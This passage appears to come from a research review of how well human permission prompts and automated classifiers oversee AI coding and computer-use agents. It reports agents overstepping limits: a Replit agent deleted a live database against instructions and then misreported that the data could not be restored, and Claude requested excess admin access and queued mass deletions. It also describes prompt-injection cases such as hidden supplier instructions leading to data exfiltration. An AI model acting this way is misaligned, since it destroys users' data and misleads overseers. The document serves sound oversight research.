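*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) describes actions more precisely. It classifies the possible consequences of an action on a phone into ten general categories and 35 specific ones, developed in workshops with 12 specialists at a large technology company. The categories include effects on the user, effects on other people and whether repeating the action changes anything. The classification began with three levels of reversibility, but the specialists found these too simple, and the final version has five.

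| How the user can undo the action | Example |
|---|---|
| At once, in a single step | Switching dark mode on or off |
| In several steps | Restoring a deleted account after proving ownership |
| In several steps, within a time limit | Retracting a message within two minutes |
| Differently at different stages | Cancelling an order before or after it ships |
| Only with outside help | Deleting an account that only customer service can restore |

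Account deletion appears twice because services differ in how they let people recover an account. A separate category covers effects that remain after an action is undone. For example, undoing an edit to a shared document restores the text, but the editing history still shows the change.

Deletions by coding agents vary just as much in severity. A deleted file is usually easy to restore if the programmer has saved it in Git, so Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check by the second model. Deleting old branches, which are parallel versions of a project, can be more serious. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. On Anthropic's ten-point harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scores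 0 and deleting rows from a live company database scores 7.

The same command can be harmless in one situation and destructive in another. The command "git reset --hard" returns a project's files to the last version saved in Git. It does almost nothing if the programmer has just saved everything there, but otherwise it can erase hours of work. Anthropic now has auto mode's checker look for unsaved work before it judges such a command. A person who sees only the command in a permission prompt would have to remember whether there was unsaved work.

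Zhang and colleagues had 15 participants record phone actions that they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Trained annotators then rated the impact of each action as minimal (an agent could safely act alone), moderate (the annotator would want to confirm first) or significant (the annotator would want to step in themselves). A typical action with significant impact was deleting an account that nobody could restore. GPT-4 also gave that rating to clearing a calculator history that was already empty. Its rating seems to have been based on the action being a deletion, rather than on what would be lost.

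People find reversibility hard to judge, so replacing "deletion" with "irreversible action" would not fully solve the problem. The first two annotators chose the same level of reversibility only 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the overall impact rating. They could often agree on whether an action needed a person's attention while disagreeing about how someone would undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a permission prompt should state whether the user can reverse the action, and how. If the software got this right, the reviewer would not have to work it out.

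A rule against deletion would also miss some of the actions that are hardest to undo. Tang and colleagues classified only 11 of the 16,118 episodes they studied as damage that was hard to reverse. Nine of these affected the wider project or systems outside it, not just the code the agent was working on. A ban on deletion might have stopped one agent that rewrote a project's Git history and deleted unsaved work, but not another that finalized a software release without confirmation, which deleted nothing. The count is uncertain, because the language model that graded the damage agreed with experts only 64 percent of the time.

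## Attention, fatigue and the form of the question

The 3 percent refusal rate for Claude Code's permission prompts could mean that the agent rarely proposes anything bad, or that people click "yes" without reading. Researchers can't tell which from logs of ordinary use, because nobody knows how many of the approved actions deserved a refusal. They can get closer to an answer by showing people an action that clearly deserves one.

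### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reported a test of this kind in August 2026, in the announcement that auto mode would become the default on most Claude Code subscriptions. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in an environment set up for it. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured.

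People refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's classifier, the AI model that checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. People and the classifier therefore both rejected 137 commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
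|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These numbers give little support for using people as a second check behind the classifier. People refused 5 percent of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. If people and the classifier had failed independently, we would expect people to have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6, so commands that got past the classifier evidently tended to get past people too.

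People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each dangerous command would appear. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts, they would make up more of the group that passed 50, and part of the drop would reflect that difference rather than fatigue.

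Fatigue within the session explains few of the misses. Of the testers who saw the command early, when they had answered few prompts, only 17 percent refused it. If all the testers had refused at that rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874.

Anthropic was defending its decision to remove most prompts, and the comparison favors its classifier in some respects. Anthropic designed the classifier to block irreversible and destructive actions, and it says the test commands were clearly dangerous but doesn't list any. The announcement also gives no wrongful refusal rate for either side in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. At Gusto, a customer that Anthropic cites, about 10 percent of sessions included a block, but Anthropic doesn't say how many blocks were justified.

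The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that this makes people careless. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory experiment in which 53 percent of 57 participants ignored a security warning while logging in to a bank, but only 36 percent of those who used their own passwords did so. In another experiment, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through the warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

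Programmers may therefore refuse more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands on their own computers, although the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Even if programmers refused three times as many, they would still catch less than half as many as the classifier did.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts the main conclusion. He thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't keep them safe, and that auto mode is a better solution. He notes that the classifier missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, the instructions for a software package might tell the agent to use a second package, which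 steals data, to download some files before running the tests. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. A human reviewer would probably approve the download too, since it looks like ordinary setup.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if people read those rare prompts much more carefully than routine ones. The test did not examine whether they do.

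### How a repeated prompt loses attention

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. It differs from tiredness, which would also dull the response to an unfamiliar prompt. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it and unconsciously compare later warnings with that model. If a new warning looks similar, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the warning itself. A dangerous command is therefore easy to miss when the prompt looks familiar. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, brain scans by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed a sharp drop in visual processing the second time people saw a warning.

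Vance and colleagues summarize a 2013 online experiment that resembles Anthropic's test. Researchers showed people a dialog box repeatedly in quick succession, then changed its text. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up study, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds. The similarity between 14 percent and Anthropic's 13.6 percent is probably a coincidence, but the older result makes Anthropic's easier to believe because it came from researchers who weren't selling a coding agent.

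Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week, and found that attention to warnings partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own devices. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance, with a new symbol, a red background or a brief animation. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), such changes led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

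People still heed some warnings despite habituation. Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in May and June 2013. Users continued past 9 to 23 percent of warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites, depending on the browser and the type of warning. When the browser could not verify a site's identity, they continued past 33 percent of warnings in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome.

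Warnings about malicious sites were almost always correct, while many of the identity warnings came from harmless mistakes in a website's setup. Chrome also repeated the identity warning on every visit, whereas Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted the site. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. People probably also learn which warnings are usually right. If so, reviewers have two reasons to pay little attention to a coding agent's permission prompts, which appear constantly and nearly always concern something harmless. Reviewers must also judge for themselves whether an action is suspicious, whereas a browser shows a warning only after classifying the site as suspicious.

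Android phones once avoided repeated prompts by listing all of an app's permissions at installation, and users had to accept them all or give up the app. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) investigated what people would refuse if they could judge each request separately. For a week, 36 people used phones modified to record which data apps accessed and to save occasional screenshots. Afterwards, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what an app had been accessing at that moment and said whether they would have blocked it.

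The 36 participants would have blocked 149 of the 423 app requests for data, or 35 percent, and 30 of them would have blocked at least one. For 53 percent of the requests they would have blocked, they thought the app didn't need the data, and for about a third they considered the data private. They would have blocked 43 percent of requests from apps running out of sight, compared with 29 percent from visible ones.

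The 35 percent is far above the refusal rate for Claude Code, but an attentive programmer would not necessarily refuse that many commands. Wijesekera's participants judged the requests with no work waiting, and refusing had no consequences for them. Many apps were also collecting data for reasons unrelated to what the person was doing, whereas most of an agent's commands serve the user's task. The study does show that a prompt for every request was never practical, since apps asked for the most sensitive permissions about every 20 seconds.

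Code review provides evidence about AI agents over a longer period. On many open-source projects, an agent submits proposed changes, called a pull request, and a person approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier part of reviewers' records to 36.8 percent in the later part. Between the first and last tenths of their experience, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent.

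Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation. They argue that reviewers who had come to trust the agents for good reasons would have approved more but inspected the code just as closely. But the fall in comments is weak evidence of careless reading, because better code would also give reviewers fewer faults to comment on. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period, which counts against a general drift towards leniency but doesn't rule out that the agents improved. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during the study.

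### Where in a task to ask

If repetition wears down attention, agents could ask less often and at better moments. Simulations in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also suggest that more prompts can worsen protection. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied where to place checks in a multi-step task, such as filling an online shopping cart.

They first watched eight people supervise real agents, which mostly let users check the result only at the end. Seven of the eight disliked this. When a result looked wrong, they typically read the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. But one participant would rather do a task personally than check an agent's every step.

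Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that places checks so as to minimize the expected time to a correct result. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time is:

T(i, j) = time to confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [time to diagnose, correct and redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified everything up to step k. The chance that the first error comes at step m is the chance that the agent gets all the steps between i and m right and then gets m wrong. The software starts from the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each point.

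Checking an agent's work early can reduce rework, but it takes the user's time. In an invented example, an agent makes 12 ten-second edits to an image and goes wrong at the second. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 edits, which takes 110 seconds. If the user also checks after the fourth edit, the agent has to redo only three, which takes 30 seconds. But if the error comes at the twelfth edit, the early check saves no rework.

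To test the model, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The agent worked at a preset speed and made preset mistakes, such as choosing a tomato instead of an onion in the game.

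The extra checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, a saving of 13.5 percent. Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors:

| Where the agent made its error | Change in total time with extra checks |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the extra checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Seventy-seven percent disagreed that the checks interrupted their flow. Each check took 38 percent less time on average, because the user had to consider only the most recent steps.

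The experiment probably overstates how much time the checks would save in practice. The agent made an error in six of each participant's seven trials, but based on the accuracy figures Zhou and colleagues used to place the checks, about a third of the runs should have been free of errors. In those runs, extra checks only add time, so they would be even less worthwhile with a more reliable agent. The human experiment also didn't include a group that approved every step, so it doesn't show how much time the checks would save compared with constant permission prompts.

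More importantly, these checks came after the work was done. That is soon enough for an image edit, which the agent can redo, but too late for an email, which it can't take back. The study also measured time rather than harm prevented. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions might need a mandatory check however reliable the agent is. They also found that people could misjudge when to check. Many participants thought shopping was too trivial to need much supervision, although agents often got it wrong.

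The large benefit of catching errors early is a reason to show users a plan before work begins. Claude Code does this in plan mode, and Zhou and colleagues recommend it.

### What the prompt tells the reviewer

A well-timed prompt is of little use if reviewers can't tell what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of them. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains, so a reviewer who sees only the command may have no idea whether to refuse.

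Even a full description of an agent's next action can leave out what makes it a violation. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can recognize the violation only if they know what went into the file several steps earlier.

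Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per kind. Every participant judged 12 proposed actions involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the actions violated the user's instructions, some in ways visible in the action itself and others only in combination with earlier steps.

The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. A second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of earlier steps. The last contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and described their combined effect. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to decide whether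 it was one.

| What the prompt showed | Violations refused | Legitimate actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 54 of 120 (45.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 68 of 120 (56.7%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 81 of 120 (67.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence | 91 of 120 (75.8%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds |

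Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts in any form. The consequence statement raised the detection rate eight points above the log's, but with so few participants this could be chance. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The evidence that the statement saved time compared with the log is a little stronger. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt.

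The consequence prompt took twice as long to answer as the short description, and people refused slightly more legitimate actions with it, though that difference could be due to chance. These drawbacks would matter more in ordinary use, where violations are much rarer than in the study. If 10 of 1,000 prompts concerned a violation and people behaved as they did in the experiment, then with the short description they would catch four or five of the ten, wrongly refuse about 80 legitimate actions and spend about four and a half hours on the prompts. With the consequence prompt, they would catch seven or eight, wrongly refuse about 140 and spend more than nine hours.

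In practice, people would probably not stay so careful through 1,000 prompts, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare. Consequence prompts therefore seem best suited to a few actions that software has already flagged as important.

The prompts also depend on the software that writes them. In the experiment, the consequence statements were always correct. In a separate test, the software that would produce them raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for 6. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the statement might easily approve a violation that it leaves out. The researchers propose testing this with deliberately wrong statements.

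Better presentation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, failed visibly or contained a hidden defect. Those who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not expose the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. They were trying to check, so a prompt that only caught their attention would not have solved the problem.

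### Planting errors to see whether reviewers are reading

An organization that relies on reviewers needs to know whether they still notice bad actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses several signs that a reviewer's attention may be fading: spending less time on each decision even as the agent's work becomes more complex, disagreeing with the agent less often, or no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise.

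Each of these signs can be misleading. A reviewer may disagree less because the agent has improved, an explanation Yu and colleagues could not rule out. In their data, the median delay between a pull request's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but they think the pull requests were probably waiting longer in a queue rather than being read more closely.

Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, avoid this problem. The organization inserts a known error and records whether the reviewer catches it. Because the right answer is known, changes in the agent's quality don't affect the result, as long as the planted errors stay equally hard to spot. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

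Anthropic's experiment used this method, with one planted command per person. That is enough to estimate the detection rate of the 1,053 people as a group, but not the rate of any one person. Even with ten planted commands, a reviewer who refused six could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent (95 percent interval). Narrowing that to ten points either way would take nearly 100 planted commands. If a programmer answered 100 prompts a day and one in every 100 was planted, that would take about 100 working days, and the person's habits could change in that time. Results pooled across a team would be available much sooner.

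The choice of errors also affects what the test measures. An obviously destructive command tests whether reviewers are reading, while a file with forbidden data that is easy to miss tests whether they understand what they read. An attentive reviewer could fail the second test because the prompt left out the necessary facts. An organization would also have to count wrongful refusals, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

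Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Reviewers who know about the planted errors might learn to recognize them without paying more attention to real ones.

Reviewers who don't know that some commands are planted might also blame the agent for them and trust it less, much as participants in the MIRA study became more likely to answer "never share" when the assistant asked for data it didn't need. Telling reviewers about each planted command as soon as they have answered would prevent that misunderstanding and show those who approved it what they had missed.

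## Whether people refuse the actions that do harm

Researchers can plant dangerous commands to test whether reviewers notice an obvious danger, but this doesn't show whether the actions people refuse in everyday use would have hurt anyone. That would require a dataset that records both the reviewer's answer and the damage each action did or would have done. Yan, Wu and the other researchers who counted refusals did not measure losses, and police and regulators do not ask about permission prompts when they record losses. This section therefore compares refusals with harm indirectly, using results from experiments and surveys and separate reports of crimes, data breaches and accidents.

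The harm records mostly describe people's own mistakes and crimes against people, because agents are too new to appear in them much. They also give totals, whereas a refusal rate is a share of actions. Nobody knows how many payments or emails went right, so a large total may mean that a kind of action is dangerous or only that it is common.

### The costliest payments look legitimate

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. The category closest to an agent's work is business email compromise, in which criminals break into or imitate an email account to trick someone into sending them money.

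| Kind of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047 million | $123,000 |
| Break-in at an organization to obtain data | 3,963 | $435 million | $110,000 |
| Leak or theft of personal data | 67,456 | $1,315 million | $19,500 |
| Malware | 893 | $19 million | $21,700 |
| Goods or payment that never arrived | 56,478 | $503 million | $8,900 |
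| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | $186 million | $5,900 |

In August 2025, the FBI received a report from people who had been about to complete a home purchase. They had wired more than $449,000 as instructed in an email that appeared to come from their attorneys. If an agent had been handling the purchase, its permission prompt would have shown a payment to the attorneys for the amount due, which the buyers wanted to make, and only the account would have been wrong.

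Yan's participants refused most of the purchases they hadn't asked for but approved about 94 percent of the actions their task required. Refusing only unrequested actions protects people from an unwanted $25 lounge pass, but it would do little against a fraudulent instruction to make a payment they already expect. The experiment didn't include a required payment with altered details, so it didn't measure how many people would notice one.

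Victims can sometimes get their money back. An FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds stepped in 3,900 times in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 percent. That rate covers only the cases in which the team had a chance to act, and the frozen money equals only about 3 percent of all reported losses. The home buyers were lucky because the full sum was still in the recipient's account. Whether a payment can be reversed therefore depends partly on how soon someone notices the mistake.

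The FBI counts crimes that victims choose to report, so its figures would leave out agent mistakes that aren't crimes, such as buying the wrong shoes or booking the same hotel twice. A shopping agent is probably more likely to make these mistakes than to wire someone's savings to a thief. The FBI labels 22,364 complaints, with $893 million in losses, as AI-related, but it uses that label whenever a complaint refers to AI, for instance because a criminal used it.

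Many victims never report. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that the true losses were more than seven times the FBI's total. The estimate builds on the FBI's data, and its figures for cryptocurrency and for AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the FBI's, so the group seems to have applied one multiplier throughout. If so, the estimate can't show whether victims of payment fraud are more or less likely to report than victims of other crimes.

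### Emails to the wrong person

Organizations in Ireland must tell the privacy regulator about any breach of personal data that puts people at risk. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it received 6,521 valid notifications in 2025, and half arose because someone sent correspondence to the wrong recipient. The total includes paper letters, such as a document put in the wrong person's envelope. The regulator separates post from electronic messages only for the 731 notifications under special rules for electronic communications companies. Wrong or outdated postal addresses caused 35 percent of those, and wrongly recorded email addresses or phone numbers caused 22 percent.

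The Data Protection Commission judged that 55 percent of the breaches reported in Ireland posed a low risk or no identifiable risk to the people concerned.

Australia has a higher threshold for reporting. Organizations there have to report only breaches that are likely to cause serious harm, according to *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*, published by the Australian privacy regulator, the OAIC. The regulator received 1,205 notifications in 2025, less than a fifth of the Irish total, even though Australia has about five times as many people.

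Misdirected email still regularly causes data breaches in Australia. The OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* attributes 71 breaches, or 42 percent of those caused by human error, to emails that sent personal information to the wrong recipient. Another 13 happened because someone emailed a group without hiding the addresses, which typically exposed 47 people. In the next six months, human error caused 193 breaches, or 37 percent of the total, according to the OAIC's *Latest notifiable data breach statistics for January to June 2025*. Emails to the wrong recipient accounted for 44 percent of those 193, according to *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard*, a summary by the law firm Sparke Helmore. That is about 85 breaches, or 16 percent of all those reported in the six months.

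Misdirected correspondence accounts for half of the notifications in Ireland, while misdirected email accounts for about a sixth in Australia. The gap is partly due to the Irish figure including letters. The rest probably reflects Australia's higher threshold for notification, which would exclude many minor mistakes. Based on both countries' figures, sending something to the wrong person seems to be a common accident that is usually harmless and occasionally serious.

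These counts miss many incidents. The UK regulator, the ICO, cautions that its figures cover only incidents that someone discovered and reported. A person whose agent sends a friend's medical news to the wrong contact has no duty to report it, since the rules apply to organizations. Organizations also decide whether a breach is serious enough to report. Breach notifications in Ireland fell by 16 percent in 2025, and the Irish regulator says this could mean better practice or more breaches that organizations chose not to report. It has begun checking the internal records that organizations must keep of every breach.

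Most of Yan's participants refused an unrequested public post, and the students who used OpenClaw wanted to see an email before it went to a professor. But a sender usually did mean to send the email that was misdirected. Like the payment for the house, it is part of the task but has one wrong detail. A reviewer who only considers whether they want the message sent will approve it, but may catch the mistake by reading the recipient's name or opening the attachment. The preview the students wanted is therefore better suited to the recorded harm than refusing some kinds of message.

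### Passwords, personal data and system access

Wu's participants often withheld passport details, Social Security numbers and account passwords. Loss records most clearly support their caution about passwords. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints about account takeovers, in which a criminal gains control of someone's account. Reported losses totaled $360 million, or roughly $77,000 per complaint. In Ireland, 34 percent of the breaches at communications companies involved phishing, and in several cases criminals used text messages to trick customers into giving up passwords or one-time codes.

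Judging by the loss figures, participants who withheld a password acted sensibly, even where Wu and colleagues counted this as a mistake. The same figures make participants' willingness to share unneeded data look worse. One request in the study would have passed the contents of the user's emails to a search tool, and an inbox may contain password-reset links as well as private correspondence.

Participants withheld a child's name more than any of these, but the harm from sharing it is harder to judge. The FBI doesn't report how much money people lose when someone learns a child's name, and parents probably aren't worried about money.

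Harm from access to computer systems varies widely in scale. In the second half of 2024, Australian organizations reported 247 breaches from attacks such as hacking, phishing and stolen passwords. The median breach affected 182 people, but the average was 15,357 because a few were very large. When staff released or published information by accident, the median breach affected one person and the average was 211.

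The FBI's loss figures for ransomware and malware, which are small compared with those for payment fraud, leave out much of the damage. The ransomware figure omits lost business, wages, files and equipment, and some victims report no amount at all. The FBI also gives each complaint only one crime type, so it may count a break-in that ends in a fraudulent transfer as business email compromise. Its category for break-ins to obtain data excludes personally owned computers, where many people run their agents.

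Practitioners' statements and behavior differ on how much control to give agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 56 percent of practitioners said they would never grant an agent full control of a computer. Yet a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, which can give an agent nearly as much freedom if the user's account has wide powers.

An agent can also ask for too much access while doing what the user wants. For example, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked it. A reviewer who expected a prompt about billing access could easily have approved the request without checking the role's name.

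### Deletions, which rarely reach an official record

The FBI has no crime category for accidental deletion, and a privacy regulator hears about a deletion only if the lost data was about other people. The evidence on accidental deletions is therefore mostly individual stories.

The best-known case dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then incorrectly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

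In 2026, an open-source agent started to empty the inbox of a safety researcher at Meta. Neither she nor Lemkin saw a permission prompt before the deletion, so neither could refuse. Both cases confirm that people object to destructive deletions, but they don't show whether a reviewer would have caught the deletion if its prompt had appeared among dozens of routine ones.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, includes cases of this kind. It draws heavily on news coverage, which favors dramatic losses and well-known victims. A programmer who restores an afternoon's lost work from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. The database also can't be used to calculate how often deletions cause harm, because it doesn't count the harmless ones.

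The logs that Tang and colleagues studied depend less on publicity. Only 11 of the 16,118 objections in them concerned damage that was hard to reverse, so serious damage seems rare even among actions that people dislike. But the logs came mostly from software projects with saved versions, where mistakes are easier to undo than in an inbox.

Rare deletions can still be very large. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster). Claude also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. The company chose this example to show that its classifier works, so it is evidence that such actions occur, but not of how often.

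### How many agent actions are irreversible

Reviewers have few chances to prevent lasting damage if an agent rarely takes irreversible actions. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, were irreversible. The company gives sending an email to a customer as an example.

Claude classified each call from its context, and it could not reliably tell real actions from tests and simulations. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and a task with hundreds of small file edits counts far more in the sample than a three-step task. The share could be much higher for an agent that mainly handles correspondence.

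Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If an agent makes 100 tool calls in a task and each has an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one is irreversible is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent.

Irreversible actions also aren't necessarily harmful. Claude rated the risk of groups of similar actions on a scale from 1 to 10. Sending automatic meeting reminders, which can't be undone, scored an average of 1.7, while retrieving patients' medical records for users scored 4.4, even though it leaves the records unchanged. The 0.8 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the share of actions that are dangerous, which nobody has measured well.

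### Serious harm under manual and automated review

A comparison that Anthropic published in August 2026 comes closest to directly linking human review and harm. The company took Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

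Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on Anthropic's ten-point harm scale. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Auto mode was not yet the default, so they chose whether to use it, and those who did may have had different projects, better backups or more experience. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or a margin of error, and it had an interest in the result.

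Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which cause serious harm, and the systems flag all six. If they flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions in total, the harmful share is 6.3 percent for manual mode and 2.4 percent for auto mode, even though the two modes are equally safe. These numbers are invented, but auto mode could plausibly produce extra flags, for example if the systems flag sessions in which the classifier has just blocked something alarming.

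Some of the harm in the manual group may also have come from actions that no person reviewed. Manual mode applies standing rules that let any Python program run without review, while auto mode suspends them so that the classifier can check each command. If an agent did damage through such a program, the cause was the user's broad rule rather than a misjudged prompt.

A better test would randomly assign sessions to the two modes and check all of them for harm. Until someone runs that test, Anthropic's planted-command experiment is stronger evidence about reviewers than the flagged sessions are, because people and the classifier judged the same commands. The flagged sessions add some evidence of harm that happened in real work, but they can't show how much of the difference between the modes is due to the form of review.

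### What most refusals are for

Even without a better dataset, we can estimate how many refusals stop something dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude Code users see 10,000 permission prompts and that ten of the proposed commands are clearly dangerous. Users refuse 3 percent of prompts, or 300. If they catch dangerous commands as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, 13.6 percent of the time, about 1.4 of the 300 refusals would stop one of the ten dangerous commands.

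The share of refusals that stop a dangerous command is:

(danger rate × detection rate) ÷ refusal rate = (0.001 × 0.136) ÷ 0.03 = 0.45 percent

In this example, more than 99 percent of refusals stop something other than a dangerous command. Moderate changes to the danger rate don't alter the conclusion. If one prompt in every 100 were dangerous, about 4.5 percent of refusals would stop a dangerous command. For that share to reach half, about one prompt in nine would have to be dangerous, which is unlikely for an agent that people use for daily work. Better reviewers wouldn't change the result much either. If users caught all ten dangerous commands and still refused 300 prompts in total, those ten would make up only 3.3 percent of refusals.

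The calculation combines a refusal rate from ordinary users with a detection rate from paid testers. "Dangerous" here covers only commands like the planted ones. Some of the other refusals would have prevented smaller losses, such as an hour of pointless work.

Most refusals must therefore have some reason other than preventing serious harm. Practitioners say they have refused requests because the request did not fit the task, they preferred a different method, or they would rather do the step themselves. A programmer who rejects a command for one of these reasons is using the approval prompt to steer the agent.

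The few refusals that stop a dangerous command may justify all the others if the command would have wiped out a company's data. A refused command is also more likely to be dangerous than an approved one. In the example, 0.45 percent of refused commands are dangerous, five times the rate of 0.09 percent among approved ones. But both rates are so low that a refusal is little help in judging whether a particular command is dangerous.

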